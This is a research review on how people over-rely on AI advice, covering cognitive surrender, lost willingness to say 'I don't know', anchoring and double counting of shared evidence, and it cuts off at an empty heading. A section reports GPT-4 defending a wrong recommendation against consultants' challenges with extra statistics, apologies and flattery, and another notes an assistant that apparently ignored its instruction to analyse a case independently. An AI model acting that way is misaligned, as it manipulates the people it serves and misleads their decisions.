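Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*: adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person delegates one defined step and stays in charge of the reasoning. A buyer who has read the whole file and asks the assistant to calculate the cost per usable part is offloading, whereas one who asks which supplier to choose and signs without checking the answer is surrendering.

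In their three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

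In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each puzzle, the chatbot followed hidden instructions, chosen at random, to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. People typed in their own answers and could ignore the chatbot.

They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave round this to a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, which implies a break-even accuracy of 15 / (25 + 15), or 37.5%. (The unrounded figures give 36%.)

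The chatbot was right about half the time, which was often enough for its help to outweigh the harm from its wrong answers. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, around 5 percentage points more than people working alone. Skitka's student pilots also did better overall with advice, even though wrong advice hurt their performance.

These averages include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it, and its right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points.

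Confidence rose more than accuracy. After the last puzzle, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not measurably less confident.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often people gave up thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people commonly make on the puzzle, so some participants would have given it anyway. Shaw and Nave count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, but a person might have worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and opened the chat only to confirm it. The comparison with people working alone accounts for such mistakes. It shows that the chatbot's wrong answers led more people to answer incorrectly, but not whether they skipped the reasoning or did it and then abandoned their result for the chatbot's.

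### Deadlines, payment and feedback

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but didn't clearly make them more dependent on the AI. In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the chat slightly less often than people without a deadline (50% against 54%) and followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). The deadline cut accuracy by 13 percentage points on puzzles with the chatbot and by 14 on a puzzle without it.

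In a pooled analysis of the experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without it. Most of that drop came from people who rejected the wrong answer but failed to solve the puzzle.

The third experiment, with 450 people, was more encouraging. Participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right, rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers.

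The comparison with people working alone is less encouraging. The last two columns of this table are derived from the published accuracy rates.

| | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Loss from wrong answers | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 14 points | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 12 points | 31% |
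| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 19 points | 53% |

When the chatbot was wrong, payment and feedback raised accuracy by 15 points, but they raised unaided accuracy by 22. Compared with working alone, wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 19 points in the paid group and 12 in the unpaid group. The unaided figures in the third experiment come from a single puzzle per person, so this difference could easily be chance. Even so, there is no sign here that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

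That makes sense, because people who try harder, like the careful buyer, have more right answers to lose. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the money rather than the feedback.

People who said they trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot might also have raised people's trust in it. In the first experiment, people who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at resisting wrong advice.

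### People stop saying "I don't know"

People who haven't seen enough evidence can decline to answer, and in many jobs they should. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people that tested how AI advice affects that choice. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

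In the first experiment, people said "I don't know" 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, people said "I don't know" 44% of the time without the AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also measured how often people were right. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

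| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without and with AI | Correct, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 (payment rule repeated at every question) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4 (AI answer always shown) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

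In Study 2, average confidence on a 0-to-100 scale rose from 30 without the AI to 76 with it when no money was involved, and from 38 to 74 with payment.

In the unpaid half of Study 2, wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% with the AI. About 16 of those 34 points correspond to the fall in "I don't know", and the other 18 to a fall in right answers. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

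People in Study 2 asked for the AI's advice slightly less often when money was at stake (4.9 times out of six, compared with 5.4). They also gave more right answers, but still far fewer than people without the AI. Under the payment rule, someone who is less than 50% sure should decline to answer. Based on the percentages in the table, people with the AI lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, while people without it lost about 8 cents.

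In Study 3, payment raised "I don't know" answers by 9 points without the AI and by 6 with it. That difference could be chance, so the result doesn't support Marcoccia and colleagues' expectation that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline to answer.

The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", and they paid a basic fee of only 30p. Some people who would have skipped a question may have copied the AI's answer because it was available. That would explain part of the fall in "I don't know" answers, but not the loss of right answers.

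These experiments show that people often accept an answer in front of them instead of working one out or admitting ignorance, and that they feel more confident afterwards. But the experiments used puzzles and film trivia, and none gave people two documents that disagreed, so they don't show how people weigh conflicting sources. A visible conflict might make people more cautious, if they read far enough to find it.

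### When deferring makes sense

Accepting an AI's answers without checking them may be the best use of a person's time if the AI is usually right and checking is slow. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In their first experiment, a person who copied every answer from the chatbot would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average person working alone, and with far less effort.

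Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worth doing. Suppose an AI's draft contains a serious error with probability *q*, and that finding the error, if there is one, takes *k* minutes on average. Repairing it takes *r* minutes, while missing it costs *c* minutes of someone's time later. The first minute of checking has roughly a *q*/*k* chance of finding an error and saving *c* − *r* minutes. It is worth spending if the expected saving is more than a minute, which is true when

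*q* > *k* / (*c* − *r*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but 600 to sort out if it gets through. Checking saves time on average if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. If a missed error takes only an hour to sort out, the threshold rises to 10%, and it is sensible to accept answers without checking from an AI that is right 95% of the time. This threshold for checking a draft is different from break-even accuracy, which concerns whether having the AI helps at all.

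Each extra minute of checking is less likely to find an error than the last, because the draft is less likely to still contain one. A worker who knows the AI's true error rate should stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to the threshold. At the higher cost, if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the worker should check for about 12 minutes and will still miss an error in 0.85% of drafts. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the worker should check for about 4 minutes and will miss errors just as often. Under these assumptions, as long as checking is still worthwhile, a better AI makes careful work faster but no more accurate.

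A worker who believes the AI makes errors in 1% of drafts, when the true rate is 10%, checks for less than a minute and lets errors through in 8.5% of drafts. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the missed errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate too much, and the quality of their work falls. Underestimating it leads workers to do more by hand and lose some of the benefit of using AI.

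Lijo tested the theory with AI reviewers instead of people, so we don't know how closely staff follow it. Still, the theory explains why a low rate of checking isn't evidence of over-reliance without some estimate of how much checking would be best. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) makes the same point about factory inspection and adds that people often make an automated system less accurate by interfering with it.

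The theory also assumes that whoever decides how much to check bears the consequences of a missed error, but often someone else does. If a buyer can approve a supplier in two minutes and the factory pays for the returned parts next year, skipping the file may benefit the buyer but harm the factory.

### Telling delegation from carelessness

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what the participants could have known beforehand, and they didn't know how often the AI was wrong. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly on most of them, though all three failed to identify the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy. Someone used to models like these could reasonably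 expect a right answer.

A better test is to tell people how often the AI is wrong, then vary that rate and how serious a mistake would be. People who delegate sensibly should check more when errors are more common or more serious. Lijo points out that the BCG experiment varied neither, so it can't settle the question. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged that an invented case wasn't worth much checking.

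People respond to incentives to some extent. In an experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people over-relied on the AI less when the bonus for doing the task properly was larger. Payments also made people follow wrong answers less often in experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues. These results suggest that people can stop themselves from accepting an AI's answer, but they don't show that people check enough.

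In the game-show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, people relied less on the worst AI adviser when they knew its accuracy, which suggests that people who didn't know relied on it partly because they misjudged how accurate it was. But even those who knew sometimes switched to its answers, which is much harder to defend as sensible delegation.

Confidence also helps show whether someone delegated knowingly. Someone who did should be about as confident as the AI is accurate, and should be able to say that they haven't checked the answer. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) similarly counts delegation as rational if people either keep the ability to do the work or recognise accurately what they have given up. The participants in Study 2 who reported 76% confidence but got only 10% right had badly misjudged the AI, their own knowledge or both.

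An organisation can check for this by sampling AI answers that its staff accepted and asking them what they checked, how often they think the AI is wrong and what an error would cost. It can then compare their replies with the record of which documents they opened and with the AI's measured accuracy. If staff believe the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the true figure is 10%, they need better information. If they know the error rate and still approve an expensive decision in a minute, they may have no reason to care about the outcome.

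Showing that an AI is safe to leave unchecked requires a large audit. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors.

### How often models guess

Deferring is also riskier if the AI gives a firm answer even when it doesn't know, because the user can't tell which answers need checking. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. A model that always guessed when it didn't know would score 100%, and one that always declined would score 0%.

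The rates vary widely among the leading models and change quickly. On the current version of the benchmark, the lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% on the previous version for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These are not overall error rates. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score of 67, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, implies that it gets about 12% of all questions wrong, even though it guesses on more than half of those it can't answer. A model that guesses less may also know less, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the one whose mistakes are easiest to spot.

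The benchmark tests recall of facts, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant overlooks an amendment when it has the contract open. An organisation can test for that by taking some of its old files, removing the document that decides each one, and counting how often the assistant still recommends an answer.

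## When a wrong answer distorts how the evidence is read

Reading the whole file doesn't always protect people from an AI's mistake. In BCG's brand case, a consultant could have read every interview and still recommended the brand GPT-4 suggested. Anchoring would do it, if the consultant started from that brand and moved away from it too little. So would *selective reading*, which means interpreting ambiguous evidence in favour of the suggested answer, for instance by taking a doubtful remark in an interview as support for the brand. The consultant might also have *counted shared evidence twice*, by treating GPT-4's recommendation as fresh evidence when it rested on a spreadsheet they had already weighed. (Economists call this correlation neglect.)

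The recommendation would be the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

### Judging before or after the AI

Researchers usually test for anchoring by changing the order of events. If an AI's answer acts as an anchor, a wrong one should mislead people more if they see it before forming a view than after.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read seven witness statements about each of three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave its own rating, which agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The other half gave their own judgement first, then saw the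 AI's rating and confirmed or modified it.

In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. The first figure is effectively unaided accuracy, so one wrong rating lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points.

Judging first didn't protect people for long. Once they saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the group that had seen the rating from the start. That difference could be due to chance.

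Only 25 of the 150 people chose the AI's rating at the confirm-or-modify step. The published counts imply that 67 chose "medium", which lay between the AI's rating and the one the statements supported, as anchoring would predict. But the buttons may have encouraged this choice, because being asked to "modify" a rating of "high" suggests changing it to "medium".

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer statements and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, people rated guilt at 18 on average before seeing a wrong AI rating and 28 after seeing one. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong ratings made people less sure, but the averages stayed on the correct side of the scale. At the confirm-or-modify step, about 30% of each group got all three of the AI's wrong cases right, so once again, judging first made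 no lasting difference.

The statements in each case all pointed the same way, so the AI's rating was the only thing in conflict with them. X-rays are more ambiguous. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible abnormalities in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions at once, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. These are their results on the abnormalities that radiologists tend to agree about:

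| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI at once | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

The differences are in the direction that anchoring predicts, but with so few radiologists the 4-point gap could easily be chance. Their responses to a red flag, which appeared whenever the AI was at least 60% confident that an abnormality was present, are stronger evidence. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 20% of the abnormalities just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who judged first. Some increase is expected because the AI was slightly more confident above the threshold, but the increase was 13 points larger in the first group, probably because of the flag.

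The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answers only about 5% of the time. They may have been anchoring on their first answers, which would protect them from the AI's mistakes but also stop them from correcting their own. Because the AI was right 94% of the time, this did more harm than good. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others.

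In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. Someone who started at 20 and saw the AI's 40 would typically end near 30. Some movement towards an AI's answer is sensible, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates will usually be better than either. But participants moved towards the AI's figure whether it was better or worse than their own, and they moved further under time pressure.

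Whether people see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter less when the AI is strong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 US physicians on difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional reference sources alone, they scored 75%.

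### Reading the evidence to fit the answer

Selective reading is harder to demonstrate because it happens while a person interprets a document, before there is any answer to record. Alberdi's team suspected it in their mammography study but couldn't distinguish it from a less thorough search. A direct test would be to have people rate the same evidence with and without seeing the AI's answer.

The closest evidence is people's own accounts of why they changed their minds. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience on questions from the US medical licensing exam. After each answer, they read an analysis by one of eight AI models and could change their answer. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

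| Model | Model's own accuracy | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3 SFT) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
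| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3 DPO) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |

The last two models are versions of the small Llama model with different further training. Every model helped more often than it harmed, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro caused no harmful changes. But the differences between the stronger models are tiny. The percentages for GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are consistent with about 80 responses each, which would mean two, one and three harmful changes respectively.

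One participant answered a question about cervical cancer correctly, then switched after reading that a virus integrates into the host's DNA, "leading to the disruption of normal cell cycle regulation". The phrase made another option look right. Cheng and colleagues classify this as anchoring on a detail the AI emphasised, but it also resembles selective reading, since the participant reinterpreted the question in light of one phrase. In 19 cases, people switched to a wrong answer after reading an AI analysis that had reached the right one, so copying the AI's answer can't explain every harmful change.

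In 58.9% of the cases that the researchers classified, people said they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source, which is closer to simply accepting its answer than to misreading the evidence.

The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without an AI, so some changes in both directions may have been second thoughts. Even the wrong analyses seem to have done more good than harm. After reading one, people changed from a wrong answer to the right one 32 times, and the published rates imply no more than about 15 changes from right to wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* likewise found that clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's suggestions.

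To test whether wording alone could cause harm, Cheng and colleagues had each model present the same facts in its own style. An AI then read the results in two roles, as a rational decision-maker and as one with human biases. With Llama 3.1 8B's wording, the rational reader was right 80.1% of the time and the biased one 74.0%. With GPT-5.1's wording, the figures were 92.3% and 91.9%. The better models' wording therefore seems to reduce the effect of bias, but the biased reader was an AI told to be biased, and nobody has yet run this comparison with people.

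### When the AI defends its answer

A person who doubts an AI's answer may ask the AI to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 consultants tried to check GPT-4's recommendation in BCG's brand case. GPT-4 tended to defend its original answer, and did so more strongly the harder they challenged it.

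At first, the AI added statistics and analysis that supported the same brand. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be more careful, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a broader mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that consultants hadn't asked for much of the data, which could overwhelm people into overriding their own judgement.

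Walsh counts 4,339 prompts. If only 72 people had written them, each would have written about 60 in at most an hour, so the total probably covers all 244 consultants who had GPT-4. Stackpole (2026) also gives the figure of 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. If the total does cover all 244, fewer than a third of them challenged GPT-4's answer.

These accounts describe GPT-4's replies but don't report how many of the 72 chose the wrong brand, or how they would have done if GPT-4 had conceded. The accounts therefore can't show that its persistence caused errors. The blogger Stephen Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer. The model's age is a good reason to repeat the study, but his doubt about the case is less convincing, since 84.5% of the consultants working alone chose the brand that BCG considered right.

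GPT-4 had the same spreadsheet and interviews throughout these conversations. In later replies it could have pointed out something the consultant had missed, but it couldn't add new facts about the company. A consultant who grew more confident each time it restated the same figures was counting those figures more than once.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A simplified version of the brand case shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose two brands seem equally likely to be the better investment at the start. The spreadsheet favours the wrong brand 4 to 1, meaning that figures like these would be four times as likely if that brand were the better investment. The interviews favour the right brand 10 to 1. If the two sources are independent, the combined odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the right brand, a probability of 71%.

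Now suppose an AI reads only the spreadsheet and recommends the wrong brand. The recommendation adds nothing for someone who has already read the spreadsheet, so the probability should stay at 71%. But if the person treats it as new evidence of equal strength, they multiply by four again:

10 to (4 × 4) = 10 to 16

The probability the person assigns to the right brand falls to 38%, so they choose the wrong one. They read both documents and judged each correctly, and their only mistake was about where the AI's answer came from.

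The same calculation would be correct if the AI had instead used a market survey the person hadn't seen, which also favoured the wrong brand 4 to 1. The recommendation would look the same in both cases, so the person needs to know what evidence the AI used.

Double counting can also inflate confidence without changing the decision. If the AI had read only the interviews and recommended the right brand, a person who counted the interviews twice would put the odds for that brand at 100 to 4, or 96%. They would choose correctly, but might skip a check they would have made at 71%.

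*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independence matters. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. Based on one positive judgement alone, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both suspect the disease and their judgements are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, its agreement should leave the probability close to 6.5%.

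Seeing the person's answer can also influence the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's view, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it didn't. A doctor who took its agreement as an independent second opinion would partly have been counting their own opinion twice.

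### Two models of when this does harm

Amin and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in February 2026. A person estimates an unknown quantity with help from an AI. Each has seen some of the clues in a common pool, and the *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen. The person knows how good both estimates are but wrongly treats them as independent.

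Let *S* be the precision of what the person knows without the AI, and *A* the precision of the AI's estimate. Precision is higher when errors are smaller, and the person's average squared error when working alone is 1/*S*. With the AI, it becomes:

1 / (*S* + *A*) + 2λ*A* / (*S* + *A*)²

The first part is the error the person would make if there were no overlap, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The total is worse than 1/*S* when

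*A* < (2λ − 1)*S*

Assistance therefore does harm only if the person already has more than half of the AI's clues and the AI is weak compared with the person. When the overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps. At 75% overlap, the AI must be at least half as precise as the person to avoid doing harm.

The formula also implies that double counting can raise the average squared error by at most an eighth. This worst case occurs when the AI adds no new information and is a third as precise as the person.

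The same research group also built a version of the model for yes-or-no decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, add a measure of trust, β, which is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence. A β of 1 means taking it at full strength, and a lower value means discounting it. They also allow for people who notice some of the overlap. For a person who notices none, harm becomes possible when

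λ > 1 − β/2

At full trust, the threshold is again an overlap of 50%. For someone who gives the AI half weight, it rises to 75%. Trusting the AI less can therefore protect a person who double counts, although it also wastes good advice. A stronger AI can even make such a person less accurate, because it gives them more duplicated evidence to count, until its new information starts to outweigh the duplication.

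The harm is small on average in this model too. If a person who is right 76% of the time alone uses an AI that is right 69% of the time, with 90% overlap and full trust, their joint accuracy is about 75%. Double counting at full trust never lowers accuracy by more than about 1.4 points, whatever the other values are. Overtrusting a weak AI can lower it much more.

Double counting could still be a cause of the 19-point drop at BCG. The model averages over every case a person meets, including those where the AI is right, whereas the BCG experiment tested one case that GPT-4 got wrong. In a single case, double counting can reverse the decision, as it does in the two-brand example. Judging by the model, though, an assistant that lowers accuracy by several points across ordinary work probably has some other problem as well.

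### What the data show so far

Amin and colleagues had no data, but Kong and colleagues tested their own version on ChatBench, an existing experiment. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's response and answered again. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% on the first answers to 82.4% on the second.

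The workers' main problem was giving the AI too little weight. Kong and colleagues estimate β at 0.285, so workers gave its evidence just over a quarter of the weight they should have. Their accuracy was 85.1% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. In a simulation, choosing whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question, raised the workers' accuracy to 87.7%.

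The same rule made people 1.4 points less accurate with Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model. Kong and colleagues suggest that workers could judge the model's reasoning as well as its answer, whereas the rule couldn't account for the reasoning.

Some of this distrust may be anchoring. ChatBench's workers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, like the radiologists who almost never revised a diagnosis. The workers might have given the AI's answer more weight if they had seen it first.

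ChatBench couldn't test the prediction that assistance does harm. At the workers' level of trust, harm would require an overlap above 86%, and the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data ruled out the assumption that workers ignored overlap completely, but couldn't show how well they allowed for it.

Overlap was about 20% in maths, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. It may be much higher when a person and an AI work from the same short file, as in an audit or a supplier decision, so those are better places to look for harm. Even then, overlap may be incomplete, because each may notice things the other misses.

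### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance without checking | The person never opens the decisive document | Compare which documents people open with and without the AI |
| Anchoring | The answer lies between the AI's and the one the evidence supports | Show the AI's answer before or after a first judgement |
| Selective reading | The same passage seems stronger or weaker once the AI has answered | Have people rate each document with and without the AI's answer in view |
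| Counting shared evidence twice | The person judges each document well but reaches the wrong total | Tell half the people exactly what the AI read |

The analysis should start with which documents each person opened, because someone who never opened the interviews can't have misread them. For people who opened everything, the most useful clue is how they rated each document. Suppose consultants rate the interviews as strong evidence for the right brand whether or not they saw the AI's answer, but those who saw it choose the wrong brand more often. They are reading the interviews correctly, so the problem is anchoring or double counting.

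Participants may stay close to the AI's answer because they treat it as new evidence or because they anchor on it. Telling half of them that the AI saw only the spreadsheet helps separate these explanations. If that restores their accuracy, they had probably been treating the answer as new evidence, and displaying the AI's sources next to its recommendation would help. If they still stay close to the AI's answer, anchoring is more likely, and the timing of the answer matters more. The result isn't conclusive, since hearing that the AI missed the interviews could also lower people's trust in it generally. A third group could be told that the AI used a separate survey. If people understand that an AI that read only the spreadsheet is drawing on evidence they already have, they should give more weight to the one that used the survey.

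Researchers can also test for anchoring by varying how much time people have. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes a design in which people first learn that an AI is usually right. They then get different amounts of time to solve problems, including some that the AI gets wrong but they know enough to solve themselves. If they reject the AI's wrong answers more often when they have more time, they were probably adjusting too little from those answers when they had less.

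It also helps to record each person's choice before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether someone who agrees with the AI was following it. But making a first choice can also anchor a person's later judgment, which is another reason to include a group that uses the assistant as people would at work.

An organisation without enough people for all these comparisons can still avoid all three distortions by hiding the AI's answer until the person has decided, and then leaving that decision unchanged. *Beyond AI advice* tested such an arrangement, in which a second person decided whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. In every dataset, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

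## Choosing what the assistant shows and when

An organisation that hides the AI's answer also loses any help the answer could have given, but there are less drastic options. In the supplier example, the assistant could name a supplier, quote the inspector's note without naming a supplier, set out the case for each supplier, or wait until the buyer has written down a first choice. Each design prevents some errors but either takes time or means that people no longer take some good advice.

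### An answer or only the evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. It produced these parts separately, so the researchers could show some and hide the rest.

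They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker was least sure of its verdict. It was right on only 60.5% of them, so people who followed it had something to lose. One group worked without the fact-checker and nine others saw different parts of its output. These are the main results:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
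| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Clear fall |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Clear rise | Clear fall |
| One case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

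When shown the evidence, reasoning and verdict, people gained about 15 points if the verdict was right and lost about 16 if it was wrong. When shown only the search results and quotations, they gained 8 points if the AI was right and had no measurable loss if it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

An assistant may still help by giving a verdict when it is usually right. Compared with people who saw only the evidence, those who also saw the reasoning and verdict were about 7 points more accurate when the verdict was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If people responded to a better AI in the same way, adding the reasoning and verdict would make them more accurate overall once the verdict was right more than about 74% of the time. The study offers some support for this, since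 some of the fuller displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. Withholding the verdict therefore makes most sense for hard cases, or where the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

The benefit of showing evidence alone is also less certain than the harm from showing the verdict. The researchers tested each of nine displays against no assistance, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong nearly a fifth of the time. They later repeated part of the experiment with more practised raters, who judged 74.1% of the same sentences correctly without help. Evidence alone no longer made a clear difference, while the full display with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

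Paying people for accuracy didn't stop over-reliance either. A bonus equal to an hour's pay raised unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61% to 67%, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much, even after reading several warnings that the information could be misleading.

Evidence can help only if people look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on the sources an AI linked to. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, with two documents one click away in the same window as the AI's prediction. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people who saw no written explanation and 55% to 57% among those who saw one, so explanations partly replaced the evidence.

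People accepted 73% of the AI's right predictions and 36% of its wrong ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so we can't tell how many wrong predictions people would have accepted without that access. The instructions also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, but people working with real files rarely get that assurance.

In an evaluative task, which evidence the assistant shows matters as much as whether it withholds a verdict. DeepMind's fact-checker had learned to search for information both supporting and contradicting each claim. An assistant that quotes only the price table would mislead the buyer about as badly as one that recommends supplier A.

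### One side or both

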